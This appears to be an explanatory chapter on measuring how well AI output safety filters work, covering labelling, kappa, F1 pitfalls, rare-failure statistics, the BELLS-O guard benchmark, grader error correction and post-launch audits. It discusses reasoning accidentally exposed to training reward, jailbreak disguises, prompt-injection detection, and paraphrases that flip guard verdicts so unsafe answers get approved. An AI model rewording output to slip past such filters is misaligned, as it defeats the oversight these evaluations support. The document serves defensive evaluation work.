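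Keeping a check separate also takes work. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research estimates that finding the error should have taken a few hours, and that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors in a couple of weeks.

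One proposed check is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward model receives. If 8% of all samples contain the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, and 100 samples would have at most a 1% chance of revealing an error that rare. For such cases, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

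## Measuring how well the filter works

A filter's old catch rate can become useless when the generator is trained against the filter, the policy changes, or a new group of users arrives, so an operator needs a repeatable test. The test starts with a written guide and labelled answers, then measures each scorer alone, and finally measures what users receive.

### Labelling the answers

The labelling guide should define each criterion, give examples of allowed and forbidden answers, and list exceptions. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of conversations that could harm users psychologically, the annotator saw all of these next to every answer. A guide for labelling first-aid answers might make an exception for mentioning fat or muscle if this helps the reader recognise a deep cut.

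Each criterion needs its own test set of acceptable and unacceptable answers, matched as closely as possible in other respects. To test a politeness scorer, for instance, an operator could collect polite and rude versions of the same facts. If all the rude answers were also false, the scorer could do well by detecting falsehood instead of rudeness.

Random sampling finds few bad answers, so researchers chose 644 answers for the psychological study to include rare cases. A language model's labels matched the annotator's on 92.4% of 2,959 judgements, but that figure applies to the chosen sample, not to ordinary conversations. The researchers used 70% of the answers the annotator had labelled to set thresholds and kept the other 30% for the final test.

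At least two people should label the same sample of answers, because one person's labels can't show where the guide is unclear. In the study for Microsoft and Goodfire, Hu and colleagues had two annotators label 571 of the 1,250 conversations independently. Two more reviewers helped settle the disagreements, and one of the original annotators then labelled the rest with the improved guide.

Raw agreement looks high when bad answers are rare. If two people each call 5% of answers harmful, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

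**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If the two people agree on 95% of answers, kappa is only 0.47. Human disagreement also limits what an operator can expect from a scorer. *MUSE* (2026) tests how models respond to harmful requests. On one distinction, its automatic grader had a kappa of 0.61 with human labels, while two people had a kappa of 0.56 with each other on a smaller sample.

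### Which number answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many of the blocks were right? | Precision |
| How many of the bad answers did the filter block? | Recall |
| How good are precision and recall together? | F1 |
| How often does a random bad answer look worse to the scorer than a random good one? | Area under the curve (AUC) |
| How many bad answers get through if the filter may wrongly block only 1% of good ones? | Misses at a fixed rate of wrong blocks |

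AUC describes how well a scorer ranks answers. It is useful for choosing a scorer before setting a threshold, but it doesn't give the error rates at that threshold. The operator should measure those by counting the filter's decisions directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 published classifiers whose wrong-flag rates came from interpolation between points on a curve. One had a reported rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

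Which scorer looks best can depend on the rate of wrong blocks allowed. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested a small Llama model trained to reason in writing before judging whether text was safe. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When wrong flags were limited to 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. A version that skipped the reasoning caught 40.0% under the same limit, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy. For the models that checked answers for false claims, average recall similarly fell from 82.9% to 35.4%.

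### How F1 can favour the worse filter

F1 is the most common headline figure for guard classifiers, and *TRACE* calls it a reliable indicator. Its formula is

**F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)**

Consider two invented filters. The strict one catches 95% of harmful answers and flags 8% of harmless ones. The lenient one catches 80% and flags 0.5%. Here are their results on a balanced test set of 2,000 answers, and on a million real answers of which one in a thousand is harmful:

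| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the balanced test | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| F1 on real answers | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Harmful answers shown | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 79,920 | 4,995 |

The strict filter scores better on the test, but in use it blocks almost 75,000 additional harmless answers to stop an additional 150 harmful ones. It is the better choice only if letting a harmful answer through is at least 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

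The reversal follows from writing F1 in terms of recall and the wrong-block rate. If there are α harmless answers for every harmful one,

**F1 = 2 · recall / (1 + recall + α · wrong-block rate)**

Wrong blocks hardly matter when α is 1 but dominate when α is 999. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) makes the same point about sound detection, where F1 depends mainly on the ratio of recall to false alarms when the sound is rare.

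Recalculating F1 at a realistic base rate helps, but F1 still doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. Reporting recall and the wrong-block rate separately lets each operator decide how much weight to give each mistake. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for Taiwan, reports false positives separately because in use they annoyed users and made the system more expensive to maintain.

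### From test results to real use

A harm-enriched test set contains far more harmful material than real traffic, so its block rate can't predict the rate in production. In the study by Hu and colleagues, filtering both prompts and answers blocked 52% of test conversations but only 0.15% of real ones. Filtering answers alone blocked 9.6% of test conversations and 0.11% of real ones. The test rate was 350 times the real one when both were filtered and 84 times when only answers were, so no single correction factor would have converted test rates to real ones for both setups.

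Recall and the wrong-block rate carry over better to real traffic because neither depends on how common harmful answers are. But they carry over only if the test answers resemble real ones, so XSTest and OR-Bench can't supply a realistic wrong-block rate. An operator can measure that rate on a random sample of real traffic and use the enriched set only for recall.

After testing each scorer, the operator should run the complete system, including any retries, ranking and fallbacks, and label its outputs. Usefulness and Harmful Exposure, described earlier, measure the complete system in this way. One answer per prompt isn't enough, because a generator can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict on a single answer from a small Llama model with the majority verdict on 20 answers to the same prompt. The single answer disagreed with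 the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three answers reduced this to about 5%. For some prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts.

### How many examples a rare failure needs

A filter that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent harmful examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

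**p ≈ 3/n**

which is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator therefore needs about 3,000 harmful examples without a single miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700.

| Harmful examples, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The rule also shows that two or three misses give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. The last version of Redwood's violence filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious items, or 0.08%, but the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is about 0.26%.

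Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur uses a version of it to argue that safety tests are informative about common failures and almost uninformative about rare ones. A model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would be unlikely to give no harmful answers to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is lower. But a clean result barely helps to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, since it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

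The examples must also be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests carry much less information than 3,000 different requests. Reports should give counts, not just percentages. As *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out, a bare "0%" doesn't establish that there were no failures. It could mean 0 failures out of 20, or 4 out of 1,000 after rounding.

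### BELLS-O

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, delay and cost. Some were guard classifiers or other specialised detectors. The rest were general language models told to reply 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The researchers built four datasets and added four public ones for disguised attacks:

| Dataset | Items | Contents |
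|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,400 | 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones |
| Answers | 1,300 | 100 harmful answers in each of 10 categories, and 300 harmless ones, all with their prompts |
| Jailbreaks | 6,406 | 720 requests, disguised with 13 techniques such as role play and secret codes |
| BET | 9,069 | 11 requests, disguised with combinations of 148 techniques |

Harmful answers for testing are scarce because models with safety training rarely write them and researchers have good reason not to publish working instructions for causing harm. Waibl and colleagues used a model without safety training, as Qwen did, and they restrict access to the results. One researcher read 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers to check their quality, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

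These are the results on answers for the five leading systems, followed by four other well-known ones:

| System | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Average delay | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (general) | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.01 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
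| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.11 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.24 |
| Lakera Guard | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s | $0.10 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s | Free |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s | $0.03 |

The differences in detection among the top five models are not statistically significant, so false alarms, delay and cost matter more in choosing between them. Qwen3Guard was as accurate as GPT-5.2 and about nine times as fast. The speed comparison somewhat favours models that the researchers ran themselves, because their times exclude network delay. Processing many answers together cut Qwen3Guard's cost to about one cent per 1,000 answers.

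Qwen3Guard did best on prompts, with 94.9% detection and no false alarms. Disguised attacks were harder to filter. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. For prompt injections, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with 0.3% false alarms, while the best general model caught 69.2%. The general models were told to look for harm, not injection, so a better instruction might narrow that gap.

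*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) concluded that general models consistently beat specialised commercial filters. This follow-up study revises that conclusion, finding that the best specialised filters have caught up on undisguised harmful content.

The true false-alarm rates could be higher than the very low rates in the test. The test excluded borderline cases, and zero false alarms among 300 harmless answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 1% by the 3/n rule, or 1.3% by the slightly different method that Waibl and colleagues used. A rate of 1.3% could mean 13,000 wrong blocks in a product that shows a million answers. The data are also almost entirely in English and contain no long conversations.

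Where test examples come from can also bias the results. In an early run on prompts, Ministral 3B scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. The researchers suspected that it recognised the style of the synthetic prompts, which another Mistral model had written. After they had an unrelated model reword those 380 prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

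### Leaked tests and unfamiliar answers

A filter's score on a test is unreliable if the filter was trained on the test items. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports a search of the training data for exact copies of items from six public tests. The complete test questions from one, PL-Guard, were in the training data. The classifier's F1 on that test was 0.997, and the developers discarded the result as memorisation. Searching for exact copies is easy, but it misses rewordings and translations.

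If only some of the test items appear in the filter's training data, the operator can remove them and test again. Hu and colleagues used a public filter that had been trained on about half of the ToxicChat prompts in their second test. When they repeated the analysis without those prompts, the ranking of the filter placements did not change.

Few developers publish their training data, so operators usually need new examples as well. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard classifiers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. All did worse on the new prompts. A version of Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell by more than half on the new prompts, while one of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only a few points. The new prompts used different disguises, such as business requests,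 and were probably harder, so leakage may not be the main cause of the drop. The Granite model, however, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict.

A filter that does well on one format may not do well on another. In *UniGuard* (2026), the specialised guard that did best on records of agents' actions was weaker at applying written policies, and a guard that did well on one test of written policies failed on the agents' records.

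Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can reverse a filter's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard model that rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% likely to be safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as only 41%. They had a model paraphrase answers and tested six guards on the results. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for less than 1% of the answers a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. Some of these percentages may rest on few answers, but they suggest that rewording often gets an unsafe answer approved. An operator can run the same test by paraphrasing each labelled answer several times and counting the reversals.

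### Checking an automatic grader

People can't label every answer in a large test, so researchers often use a language model as a grader. The grader needs its own test, with enough good and bad answers to measure how often it rejects good ones and accepts bad ones.

Hu and colleagues tested their harm grader on the 117 rewritten answers that people had judged safe, and it rated none of them harmful. A program that always printed "safe" would have done equally well, so the result doesn't show whether the grader can detect harm, as the researchers acknowledge.

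Graders can err in either direction. In *SARSteer* (2025), a grader missed only 3 of 186 harmful answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones because of their subject matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 answers that the grader had labeled unsafe and 100 it had labeled safe. They agreed with 93% of the labels, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were over harmful answers that the grader had labeled safe.

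The paper calls the resulting underestimate of harm mild, but it could be large when most answers pass. Suppose the grader passes 950 of 1,000 answers and flags 50. If 13% of the passed answers are harmful, as in the sample, there are about 173 harmful answers in total, not 50.

If the operator knows the grader's error rates, they can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978. If the grader flags a share f of all answers, catches a share r of the harmful ones and passes a share s of the safe ones, then

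**true harmful share = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)**

For the SARSteer grader, r is 0.984 and s is 0.863. If it flags 20% of a new set of answers, the corrected share is 7.4%. If it flags only 10%, the formula gives a negative number, so the error rates from the old sample don't fit the new answers.

The correction needs a fair number of human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers give a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, however many answers the grader scores. That is far too wide to measure failures that occur once in a thousand answers, so people have to read the flagged answers themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also advises against assuming that a grader has the same error rates on different models' answers. A grader that misses more of one model's mistakes will make that model look better.

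### Monitoring after launch

Appeals from users can reveal wrong blocks, but not how common they are. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 answers, 200 users appeal, and reviewers agree that 150 of those blocks were wrong. The total number of wrong blocks could be anywhere from 150 to almost 10,000, because most users don't appeal. If reviewers also read a random 400 of the blocked answers and find 120 wrong blocks, the operator can estimate the total at about 3,000.

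Approved answers also need to be audited. Suppose the filter approves a million answers, 20,000 of them with scores just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 20 harmful ones, which suggests that the group contains about 400. They also read 1,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. By the 3/n rule, those 980,000 could still include up to about 2,900 harmful answers. A different scorer can help reviewers find some of them, but only a random sample gives an estimate of how many there are.

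A filter needs retesting when the generator changes, even if the filter stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that screen prompts using a model's activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. After the update, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts in 10 of 18 tests and at most half as many in one. In the worst case, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an operator who tracked only AUC would have missed these changes.

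Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1% without any new labels. However, the operator has to keep harmful prompts out of the stored set. When they made up 1% of it, they used up the whole allowance for false alarms, so the threshold rose above their scores and the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold also doesn't show whether the filter still catches harm, so the operator needs to rerun the labelled harmful examples.

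A filter that reads only text is less exposed to this problem, because updating the generator doesn't change how the filter scores a given answer. But the new generator may write different answers and make kinds of mistakes missing from the old test set, so the operator should label a fresh sample of its answers and keep the old set for comparison. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to repeat the test on a schedule and save the answers and verdicts each time.
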